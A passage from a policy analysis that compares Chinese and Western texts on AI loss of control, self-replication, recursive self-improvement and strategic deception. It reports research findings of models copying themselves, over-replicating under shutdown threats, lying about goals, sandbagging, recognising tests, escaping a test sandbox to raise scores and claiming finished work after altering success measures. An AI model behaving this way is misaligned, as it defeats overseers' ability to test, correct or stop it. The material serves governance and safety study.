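Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. Xi had raised the subject at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was speaking of future technologies in general. His promise of human control was nearly three years old and repeated the phrase from the 2023 initiative character for character.

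The conference chair put that phrase into the closing statement but left out loss of control. The seventh point of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting* (2026), in the English text published by Jiemian, repeats Xi's measures almost exactly. The ninth point is more practical. It says that AI agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and calls for ways to trace what agents do and to raise the alarm. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but a chair's statement does not need their signatures.

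The Cyberspace Administration of China and other organisations presented a non-binding initiative on AI agents on the same day as Xi's speech. It mainly aims to get agents from different companies and countries to work together. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), it calls for common ways to identify agents, shared technical interfaces, cybersecurity measures and protection of human dignity. The "mutual trust" in its title seems to refer largely to trust between connected systems. Establishing that trust is a different problem from controlling an agent that no longer obeys its owner.

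The domestic guidelines on agents from May 2026 had been a little more direct. In the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, Chinese agencies wanted developers to block "non-compliant" behaviour (非合规行为) and called for clear "bottom lines and red lines". But complying with rules is different from being aligned with human intent, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without breaking a rule, or break a rule because its owner told it to.

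### Does 失控 include AI that escapes human direction?

MIRI, which campaigns for international limits on AI, takes Xi's line as a warning that AI could escape human control. Arcesati thinks 失控 probably refers to AI systems that go wrong, but doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it.

TC260 clearly means the same thing by losing control of AI as Western statements do. Version 2.0 describes AI that breaks away from human control, and the new principle ties 失控 (loss of control) to human survival, which a faulty self-driving car does not threaten. Version 2.0 also mentions "value alignment" (价值对齐) as one part of trustworthy AI, although TC260 does not make clear whose values it means.

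Xi's speech is less explicit, because Xi never described what would happen if people lost control. MIRI's interpretation is reasonable on balance, but it depends on TC260's text as much as on Xi's. Xi used both 防范失控 and the phrase about human control, and TC260 had put the same two expressions together in its principle ten months earlier. Whoever drafted the speech probably knew that principle. Xi's sentence could also refer to an industry that grows faster than its regulators can follow, but the shared wording makes this less likely.

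The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is weaker evidence. Arcesati suggests that the distinction could reflect concern about safety flaws in model design. TC260 uses the same terms for its classes of risk, though 衍生, rendered here as "secondary", is usually translated as "derivative". In version 1.0, the inherent risks include opaque reasoning, bias, made-up answers and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. They do not include AI seizing control, which TC260 put under the risks of applying AI in 2024. Jiang's article on version 2.0 describes it together with the derivative risks, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots.

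If Xi was following TC260's scheme, "inherent" risks are mostly technical defects, and runaway AI belongs in the other half of the phrase. The Chair's Statement fits this reading. It mentions agents' "endogenous security capacity" and the risks "derived from their application", which sounds more like cybersecurity than alignment.

### What "controllable" can mean

According to Arcesati, 可控 ("controllable") has been a constant theme in Chinese AI policy but can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sheehan and Singer are more direct about political control and write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

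The texts support the warning about 可控 ("controllable"). TC260's guardrails are meant to keep a model's output controllable, which includes censoring it. In the Chair's Statement, "controllable" describes data. The preference for domestic technology is usually expressed with a longer phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which Xi did not use in Shanghai. He used 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") and explained it in the same passage as keeping AI under human control.

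In the speech, Xi called for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控, which the official English translation gives as "safe, secure and controllable". But 可靠 means "reliable", and TC260 translates it that way. An English reader could easily conclude that Xi listed safety and security separately, when the Chinese has only 安全, followed by 可靠.

可控 ("controllable") alone should not count as agreement with the West about loss of control, so the Action Plan adds very little to the evidence. 失控 ("loss of control") and "always under human control" are stronger evidence, though the second phrase is ambiguous about which humans. The EU definition has the same gap. It refers to "humans" losing the ability to direct a model, and a government that commandeered a company's model could meet that definition.

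### Human judgment and human power

The day before Xi's speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that suggests a wider idea of human control. As Arcesati describes it in the DigiChina forum, this idea includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. On this view, people could lose control without any system disobeying them, simply by letting AI make more and more of their decisions until they could no longer judge the results.

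Parts of Xi's speech fit this wider idea. Xi asked how people should get along with machines that think and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, and called for human wisdom to guide AI. TC260's version 2.0 also includes the worry that AI tools erode people's capacity for independent learning and research, but lists it separately from AI that breaks away from human control. The measures for preventing loss of control are mainly about stopping and testing systems. The wider idea is present as a concern, but Chinese policy has not yet made it the definition of loss of control.

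A society that followed an obedient AI in everything would still be in control under the EU's definition, as long as someone could turn the system off, but might already have lost control under the essay's. If the two sides were divided this way, one could read a treaty banning "loss of control" as a ban on systems that resist shutdown, while the other could read it as a limit on how much people may delegate to AI.

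### The level of agreement

Chinese and Western statements on loss of control address the same subject but only partly agree on what the term means. TC260's version 2.0, the EU code and the IDAIS statement all cover AI that gains power against people's wishes. They differ on self-awareness and deception, and on how severe the outcome must be before the term applies.

The documents share no threshold for loss of control. Under the EU code, each developer sets its own limits for unacceptable risk. TC260 lists five grades of severity but does not state the point at which a system is out of control. The IDAIS statement says AI systems should not "unduly" increase their power, but gives no measure of what is undue.

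Under both the EU code and the TC260 text, developers should look for loss-of-control risks in their models, although neither text is law. Xi and the conference chair gave no comparable instruction.

A narrow agreement on checking might be possible, because both sides refer to the ability to switch a model off. Zhang spoke of a stop button, TC260 recommends one-click control and the EU definition includes shutting a model down. An inspector on either side could confirm that an off switch exists. It is harder to show that the switch would still work on a model trying to avoid it, and neither TC260's passages on loss of control nor the EU definition names a test for that.

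## Do they draw the same line at AI that copies or improves itself?

Self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself, is one way people could lose control of AI, since switching off the original would do little good if a copy were already running on another computer. Another is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next. This idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

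### The conditions in the Beijing line

Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) put copying and self-improvement under one red line. They declared that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The next sentence extends this to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The red line therefore covers a model that builds a better successor, even if its own code never changes, but not one that trains a much weaker model.

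The words "be able to" make this a limit on capability. A model that could copy itself unaided would cross the line even if it never did, so developers have to test for the ability rather than wait for an incident.

"Explicit" excludes approval inferred from a general instruction. If a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running, and the agent starts more copies of itself to do so, nobody has explicitly approved the copies. "Human" excludes approval by another AI system, which matters when one model reviews another model's code.

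The wording is strictest in requiring both human approval and human assistance. If a developer approves a project to copy or improve an AI system but lets the AI do all of it alone, the system has crossed the line. The signatories did not explain how much assistance is enough.

They also did not say whose approval counts. Someone who steals a model and helps it spread has given it explicit human approval and assistance, so the wording does not cover one of the more obvious ways a dangerous model could escape its developer's control.

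| Case | Approval | Assistance | Over the Beijing line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer and a model together write the code for the next model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A laboratory orders a model to train its successor, then leaves it alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down | No | No | Yes |
| A thief helps a stolen model to spread | Yes, the thief's | Yes | No, as written |
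| Engineers approve AI-written changes without reading them | In form only | Hardly any | Unclear |

The World Economic Forum (2025) later repeated the line in a looser form, giving "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line and citing the Beijing statement as a similar idea. The word "unauthorized" keeps the condition about approval but drops the one about assistance. The Forum's examples do not include self-improvement.

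### When AI writes most of the code

The line on AI that improves itself has become much harder to apply since 2024. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

Other developers use their models in similar ways, and a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), gives two examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose algorithms, then tests them automatically and keeps the best. The company has applied it to AI training. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had played an important part in its own creation, because early versions helped monitor and debug the training.

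In all these cases people approved the work and took some part in it, so the developers could argue that they have not crossed the Beijing line. But that argument weakens as the human part shrinks. If clicking "approve" counts as assistance, a laboratory could automate almost everything and still comply. Some laboratories have probably crossed the line already if assistance requires people to understand and shape each improvement. The signatories can hardly have meant to ban all AI-assisted programming, but they did not define when it becomes prohibited self-improvement.

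The commentary on 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), a business news site that republished it from the Economic Observer, tries to supply one. It describes full recursive self-improvement as a cycle in which a system finds its own weaknesses, proposes changes and makes them, goes through an independent evaluation, and needs less human labour in each round. By that standard, it finds, the public cases up to July 2026 were only partial. It proposes five tiers of regulation:

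| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | Special licence and continuous audit |
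| 5 | Improves itself through the full cycle | No unsupervised development, in principle; joint international evaluation of all experiments |

The proposal would also split up the cycle so that no system could both change itself and judge the result. This is more usable than the Beijing wording because an inspector can find out which system judged the change. But it is one newspaper's proposal and has no official standing. Western researchers are working on the same problem. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

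Even with a good definition, outsiders would depend on what companies let them see. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to assess how much AI was speeding up its work. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

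### TC260 on copying and on self-improvement

TC260 has addressed both halves of the Beijing line, at different times and in different ways. Its warning about self-replication in version 1.0 includes no condition about approval, because TC260 was describing a danger and had no need to list exceptions.

Version 1.0 also proposed little to prevent self-replication. It pairs each group of risks with technical measures, and self-replication belongs to the "ethical" group. The measures for that group are filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and giving AI systems in key sectors good emergency controls. An emergency control might stop a model that had begun to copy itself, but TC260 did not ask developers to find out whether a model could do so.

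The passage on self-improvement comes from the preface to version 3.0, dated September 2026. In the English that MIRI quotes, TC260 writes that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimisation and "recursive self-improvement". It adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what they can foresee and control.

TC260's warning about self-improvement is in one respect stronger than its warning about self-replication: it wrote in Chinese that AI has already shown (已显现出) a trend toward self-improvement, whereas in 2024 it had put self-replication in the future. But TC260 asks only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). The preface sets no limit and does not distinguish self-improvement that people have approved from self-improvement that they haven't.

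The Chinese term is also unusual. TC260 wrote 自我递归提升, roughly "self-recursive enhancement", while Chinese journalists and researchers mostly write 递归自我改进, the literal translation of "recursive self-improvement". The meanings are close enough that the official translation is fair, but a search of the framework for the usual Chinese term would miss this passage.

The nearest thing to the Beijing condition about approval is in version 3.0's list of model risks, where TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may obtain system permissions and outside resources "without authorisation" (不经授权). A model would usually need such permissions and resources to copy itself to another computer. TC260 also mentions industry reports of a model that escaped its isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve its test score.

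This part of version 3.0 reflects how much AI changed in a year. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). TC260 now calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). A limit on self-replication could be one of them, but TC260's governing principles don't name any.

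### Bletchley, the EU and company policies

The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither self-replication nor self-improvement. Its phrase "unintended issues of control" could cover both, but signing it did not commit a government to a position on either. The scientists' line is therefore missing from the only text in this set that both China and the United States endorsed.

The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law but impose no duties of their own, name the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. The EU's code of practice lists self-replication, self-improvement and AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems among the possible sources of loss of control. Developers who sign the code must assess these risks, but they may go on building such a model if they judge the risk acceptable.

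Western companies mostly measure self-improvement by its speed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "critical" threshold at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for AI that could make about two years of average progress in one. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that figure, although METR looked at benchmark scores and the policy referred to the effective computing power used in training.

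Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of research and the Beijing line on human approval, so a development can cross one without crossing the other. If a laboratory doubled its pace of research while its engineers approved and assisted with every change, it would cross only Anthropic's threshold. An agent that secretly made a small improvement to itself would cross only the Beijing line, provided the pace of research stayed the same.

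OpenAI treated self-replication less strictly in the same framework. It listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a subject it was still researching and set no threshold for it.

### What the experiments counted as replication

Self-replication seems easier to test than self-improvement, since a copy either exists or doesn't. Researchers have still reached very different conclusions.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported their finding in a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own leading models. The Fudan team tested two less capable ones, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Anyone can download the weights of these models, the numbers that make up a trained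 model and let a computer run it.

The researchers gave each model software for operating a computer, told it to replicate itself, and then did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

Whether these trials crossed the Beijing line depends on the "and" in its requirement for human approval and assistance. The researchers gave explicit approval by telling the models to copy themselves, so the models crossed the line only because nobody helped them afterwards. Arguably the team did help, by supplying the computer, the software and the weights. Under the World Economic Forum's wording, "unauthorized self-replication", the same trials would not count as a violation.

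The team's March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, answers part of this objection. Of 32 AI systems, 11 could replicate themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. In some cases a system copied itself without explicit instruction, which fits the Beijing line much better than the original experiment does.

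*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined whether a model could spread in the real world. To do so, it would have to get hold of its own weights, pay for computing power, install itself and stay running. The team divided this into 20 groups of tasks and tested five leading models on them. Given ten attempts per task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when the team used only the hardest versions.

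Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models, which dated from early 2025, did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then.

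*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. In July 2025 the laboratory placed most of the models it tested for self-replication below the yellow line and a few reasoning models above it, but none had crossed the red line. An updated report in February 2026 added a test of self-replication when computing resources were scarce.

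The laboratory also tested whether agents copy themselves more than their task requires, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave agents realistic jobs in which some copying was legitimate, such as spreading a heavy workload over several servers. They then put the agents under pressure, for instance by threatening to shut them down, and counted the excess copies. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to replicate out of control.

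| Test | What counted | Did people ask for copies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | A separate, live copy | Yes | 50% and 90% of trials |
| Fudan, March 2025 | A separate, live copy | Usually | 11 of 32 systems |
| RepliBench, April 2025 | Success at each step of spreading in the real world | Yes, step by step | Over even odds in 15 of 20 task groups; no credible threat yet |
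| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Passing a yellow or red line | Test conditions set by the laboratory | A few models past yellow, none past red |
| *Agent Matrix*, 2025 | More copies than the task needed | Only for the task | Over half of 21 models |

Two institutions in Shanghai disagree about whether AI has crossed the red line, so the split is not between China and the West. Within eight months, Fudan announced that AI had passed it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced that no model had reached it. They meant different limits by "red line". Fudan meant a working copy that a model made unaided, while the laboratory meant a level of risk that nobody should accept.

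Much of the remaining difference comes from whether a model already has access to its weights. A downloadable model running on a computer it controls does, so it can copy itself by duplicating some files and starting a program. A model that a company keeps on protected servers would first have to steal its weights, a step that RepliBench includes and the Fudan test skips. A single test for both kinds of model would probably underestimate the danger from open models or exaggerate it for closed ones. This affects China more, because the best open models are Chinese.

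*Agent Matrix* comes closest of these tests to what the Beijing signatories wrote, because it separates the copies people wanted from those they didn't. Chinese rule-makers have paid less attention to the subject than Chinese researchers have. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* lists work on quantifying agents' self-replication among new Chinese papers, but notes that a key standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies refer only briefly to frontier risks.

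### The call to limit recursive self-improvement

Campaigners in the West turned to self-improvement in 2026. On 16 July, Nobel laureates and others meeting in Rome called for measures to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. This is narrower than the Beijing wording, because a laboratory could fully automate its research and still satisfy the Rome text if it could monitor and halt the process.

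Two months later, during the UN General Assembly, three non-profits made a broader demand. *Statement on RSI 2026* (24 September 2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It complains that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asks governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts could verify. It does not propose a figure or define the point at which AI-assisted research becomes recursive self-improvement.

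The organisers were clearer about enforcement. An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems they use only internally. Covering internal systems is essential because a model could speed up the development of its successor for months before any customer saw either. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish the results, which would prevent the kind of redaction METR accepted.

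The statement also welcomed a call by more than 27 heads of state and government to keep AI under human control. Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wanted faster action and responded to the call in *We must pressure AI companies* by demanding immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the civil society statement. None of them is recognisably Chinese, whereas prominent Chinese scientists and company leaders signed the Beijing statement. TC260's warning about self-improvement can't be a reply to the civil society statement, since it came out ten days earlier.

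The leading American companies have adopted some of the same language. Anthropic said in June that "full recursive self-improvement" might increase the risk of people losing control, and that the world should have the option of a pause, The Journal reported. On 22 September OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and that nobody should pursue it unless they could do so safely. The next day, 张 (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement to Chinese readers in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, an interview with Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan.

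Ma's team is trying to make recursive self-improvement safe, and its findings show why the independent evaluation in the Huxiu proposal matters. Ma told Zhang that an AI system sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has instead changed the measure of success. People struggle to check the work because the code and reports are too long, so they end up asking the AI. Ma considers talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated but wants developers to build safety into training from the start. This duty concerns how they do the research, whereas the September statement is about whether to proceed with it yet.

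Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the same month, November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown.

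Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. A model that trained itself on the company's orders would have explicit human approval. But if "fully" means without human involvement, as it appears to, the model would not have human assistance, and Zhipu would be aiming for something its own chief executive had asked governments to prohibit.

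## Do they agree about AI that deceives people?

Strategic deception means an AI system misleading its developers or overseers about its aims or abilities. A developer who tests whether a model can copy itself learns little if the model can hide what it is able to do. But when officials write about AI and deception, they usually mean people using AI to deceive other people, with a fake video, a false news story or a scam. The remedies for the two problems have little in common, since labelling a fake video does not stop a model from failing a safety test on purpose.

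The World Economic Forum distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own, and applies red lines to both. Other statements, such as The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), merge the two. It warns that deception can help AI systems "and their deployers" to influence what people believe, which covers both a political party that runs a misleading chatbot and a chatbot that misleads people without being directed to.

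### False information and labels

When the Bletchley Declaration mentions deception, it refers to deceptive content. The governments noted risks from AI's capability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", and worried that frontier models could amplify disinformation. In its recommendations for the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, Concordia AI cited Bletchley on large-scale disinformation and the Beijing scientists on deception by AI systems, which fairly reflects the difference between them. Bletchley's mention of control problems could also cover a model that misleads its developers, but the governments did not name that case.

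China had raised false information two weeks before the Bletchley Declaration, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. In a paragraph about supplying AI products and services abroad, the Chinese text (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs) opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion and spread false information (操纵舆论、传播虚假信息) in other countries. Beijing apparently had in mind a foreign power with better technology, whereas the Bletchley governments did not say who might do this.

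China has binding rules on deceptive content. Since January 2023, companies have had to label deepfakes and similar material that could mislead the public, and rules that took effect in September 2025 call for both visible labels and marks hidden in a file's metadata. According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0 of TC260's framework also covered deepfakes that mislead or defraud people, and version 2.0 recommended watermarks and ways to trace AI-generated content.

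The EU AI Act also has rules on disclosing deepfakes and marking synthetic content, so China and the EU agree on the subject and on much of what the rules should require. They may still disagree about which content is false, since Chinese AI rules also serve to control political content. The Act separately bans some AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. In those cases the system itself deceives people, but they are members of the public rather than the engineers who have to keep it under control.

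### Official texts on models that mislead their overseers

The EU's code of practice uses "deception" in both senses. It describes deception under harmful manipulation as a way to sway large numbers of people or important decision-makers, and under loss of control as something a model might do to its developers. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) also separates these two risks.

Developers who sign the code also promise to test models in ways that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. This commitment is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted.

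California's 2025 law requires developers of frontier models to tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Most published examples of deceptive models come from such tests, so developers would not have to report them.

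Strategic deception is much harder to find in Chinese state documents. TC260's warning about AI that competes with humanity for control does not mention it, although a system that tried to take control would presumably have to hide its plans. Other parts of version 2.0 may discuss models that deceive their overseers, but the summaries by Sheehan and Singer and by Geopolitechs do not mention any such discussion.

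Version 3.0 comes closer, because in it TC260 refers to reports of a model that broke into outside systems to improve its test score. A model that cheats on a test gives its evaluators a false picture of its abilities, whether or not it has any further plan. Xi's July 2026 speech adds nothing on this point. In the passage on risk that MIRI quotes, he called on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use", which are things people do with AI.

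| Text | People deceiving others with AI | AI misleading its developers or overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Not named |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Yes | Not named |
| Chinese labelling rules, 2023 and 2025 | Yes | No |
| TC260 versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Yes | Not in the warning about losing control |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Not named |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes, under harmful manipulation | Yes, under loss of control |
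| California law, 2025 | No | Yes, as an incident to report |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | No | Yes, as a red line |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | Not its subject | Yes, as its main subject |

### The Beijing line and the four before it

The IDAIS scientists in Beijing listed deception last among their five red lines. They ruled out any system that can "consistently cause" its designers or regulators to misjudge its "likelihood or capability" of crossing one of the other four. Those cover AI that copies or improves itself, unduly gains power, helps design weapons of mass destruction or carries out damaging cyberattacks.

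The line on deception would have no content without the other four, because it covers only deception about crossing them. A model that lied about finishing a programming task, or told a user that a bad poem was good, would not cross it, but a model that pretended to know nothing about nerve agents would if it could keep its testers fooled. Vagueness in the other lines also makes this one vague. Until someone settles which gains in power are undue, nobody can say exactly when a regulator has misunderstood a model's ability to make one.

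The other four lines also depend on this one, because regulators would enforce them largely by testing, and a model that hid its abilities would pass. The word "capability" covers a model that does badly on purpose to hide what it can do, and "likelihood" covers one that hides what it would otherwise do by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

The Beijing line covers deception of regulators as well as designers, so it also covers some deception that people plan. If a company trained a model to recognise a government's test and do badly on it, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, the model would cross the Beijing line because it fooled the regulators. It would fall outside California's definition because it did not deceive its developer, although the same law separately forbids developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

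### The Shanghai statement

IDAIS made deception its main subject in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories wrote that some existing systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The signatories still made a forecast as well, writing of growing evidence that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control".

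They supported the claim about existing systems with several examples and case studies, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. One of the best-known cases at the time involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* reports that the model lied about its goals, hid its true capabilities and left itself secret notes in tests made public in May 2025. Apollo Research, which examined the model, said it did these things to undermine its developer's intentions, according to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. The tests show what the model could do under pressure, but not how often it would deceive people in ordinary use.

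The signatories wanted developers to be required to show that advanced models are safe, through evaluations, attempts to make the models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. They asked the international community for verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for research on AI that is safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety at the end.

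IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Nobody from Zhipu or ByteDance signed, although leaders of both had signed in Beijing. The Chinese signatories closest to the state were Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked institute that tests models. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting but is not on the list, though two of the laboratory's researchers are.

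### A ban on behaviour and a duty to prove safety

The Beijing line on deception prohibits an ability, while the first Shanghai request is about what developers must prove. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, because the Beijing signatories had already put the onus on developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The first IDAIS statement, which CHAI published in 2023, asked developers to satisfy regulators before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. In Shanghai the scientists put this duty first. They also described red lines as limits on what AI systems do rather than on what they are able to do.

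Deception is a good reason to make developers prove safety first. Regulators can enforce most bans by waiting for evidence that someone has broken them, but a model that deceives successfully leaves little evidence. A developer who has to prove safety can't rely on the lack of a known violation. This only helps if the developer has a test that the model can't fool.

By 2026 that was in doubt. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) describes a warning in that February's International AI Safety Report that models can recognise tests and conceal their abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week. Tests showed that the model was good at telling evaluations from real use and was not always open about knowing the difference. One outside organisation therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment.

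The Beijing signatories had suggested three kinds of evidence: rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. Developers of leading models rely on testing, the kind that deception undermines most directly. The other Shanghai proposals help a little. Monitoring after release may catch a model that behaves well only during tests, and a model that is safe by design would need less testing.

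Evidence of deception has also begun to appear outside tests designed to provoke it. SoftwareSeni's *AI Model Risk and Rogue Agents*, a software company's blog post, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that risks of autonomy and deception appeared clearly in July and August 2026 "without specific prompting". Chinese scholars are also asking for stronger evidence of safety. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a demand close to the first Shanghai request.

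### Chinese tests for both kinds of deception

The framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI treats "strategic deception and scheming" and "persuasion and manipulation" as separate risks. In July 2025 the laboratory tested 18 leading Chinese and American models for both. Most models stayed below the early-warning yellow line on strategic deception, with only some reasoning models crossing it, but most crossed it on persuasion and manipulation. No model reached the red line for either risk.

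A single score for "deception" would have hidden this difference. The results also show that a state-backed Chinese laboratory measures strategic deception even though Chinese state documents hardly mention it. On this subject, Chinese researchers are closer to Western researchers than to their own government's published wording.

### Why intent and consistency are hard to define

Deceiving someone usually means misleading them on purpose, and there is no accepted way to establish whether an AI system meant to mislead. MIRI cites a 2026 observation by Greenblatt that current models often claim to have finished work when they clearly haven't. Such a claim could be a lie, a mistake, or a habit the model picked up because people rewarded confident reports during training, and the developer sees the same false report in each case.

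The Beijing signatories avoided the problem by defining their line by effects. A system crosses it if it can "cause" people to misunderstand the system, whatever its purpose. This makes the line easier to apply but also broader. TC260 lists made-up answers among ordinary technical defects, but a model that kept making up answers about its own hacking skills might cross the Beijing line even without a strategy.

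Another solution is to measure a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) addresses deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Google DeepMind asks whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act secretly enough, to undermine human control. Evaluators can test for this without knowing the model's goals. But these abilities are likely to grow as models improve in general, so a ban on them could prohibit very capable models that have no tendency to deceive.

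The word "consistently" means that one misleading answer is not a violation, but the scientists did not say how often a model must mislead people for it to be one. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model secretly withheld or distorted information in 13% of their test cases, and in 0.4% after training against such behaviour. Neither rate clearly counts as consistent. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because they found that models sometimes behave well when they recognise a test. Even a low rate may not be reassuring, since a model could be honest almost all the time and lie only about its ability to help build a weapon.

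Consistent deception would also be the hardest kind to detect, and the known cases come only from models that someone caught. Researchers can catch some sandbagging by giving a model the same test with and without a reason to do badly, such as a warning that high scores will delay its release, and comparing the results. This fails if the model hides its ability both times.

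## Do they agree that AI must not help build weapons?

Weapons assistance means an AI system making it materially easier to build or use nuclear, biological, chemical or similar weapons. Chinese and Western authors describe this danger in more similar terms than any other. GCSP's article on the deadliest AI risks says "almost no government dissents" from the worry about biological and chemical weapons, and there is little reason to doubt it. But Chinese and Western authors have different weapons and users in mind, and they disagree about how much help is too much.

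### Which weapons, and in whose hands

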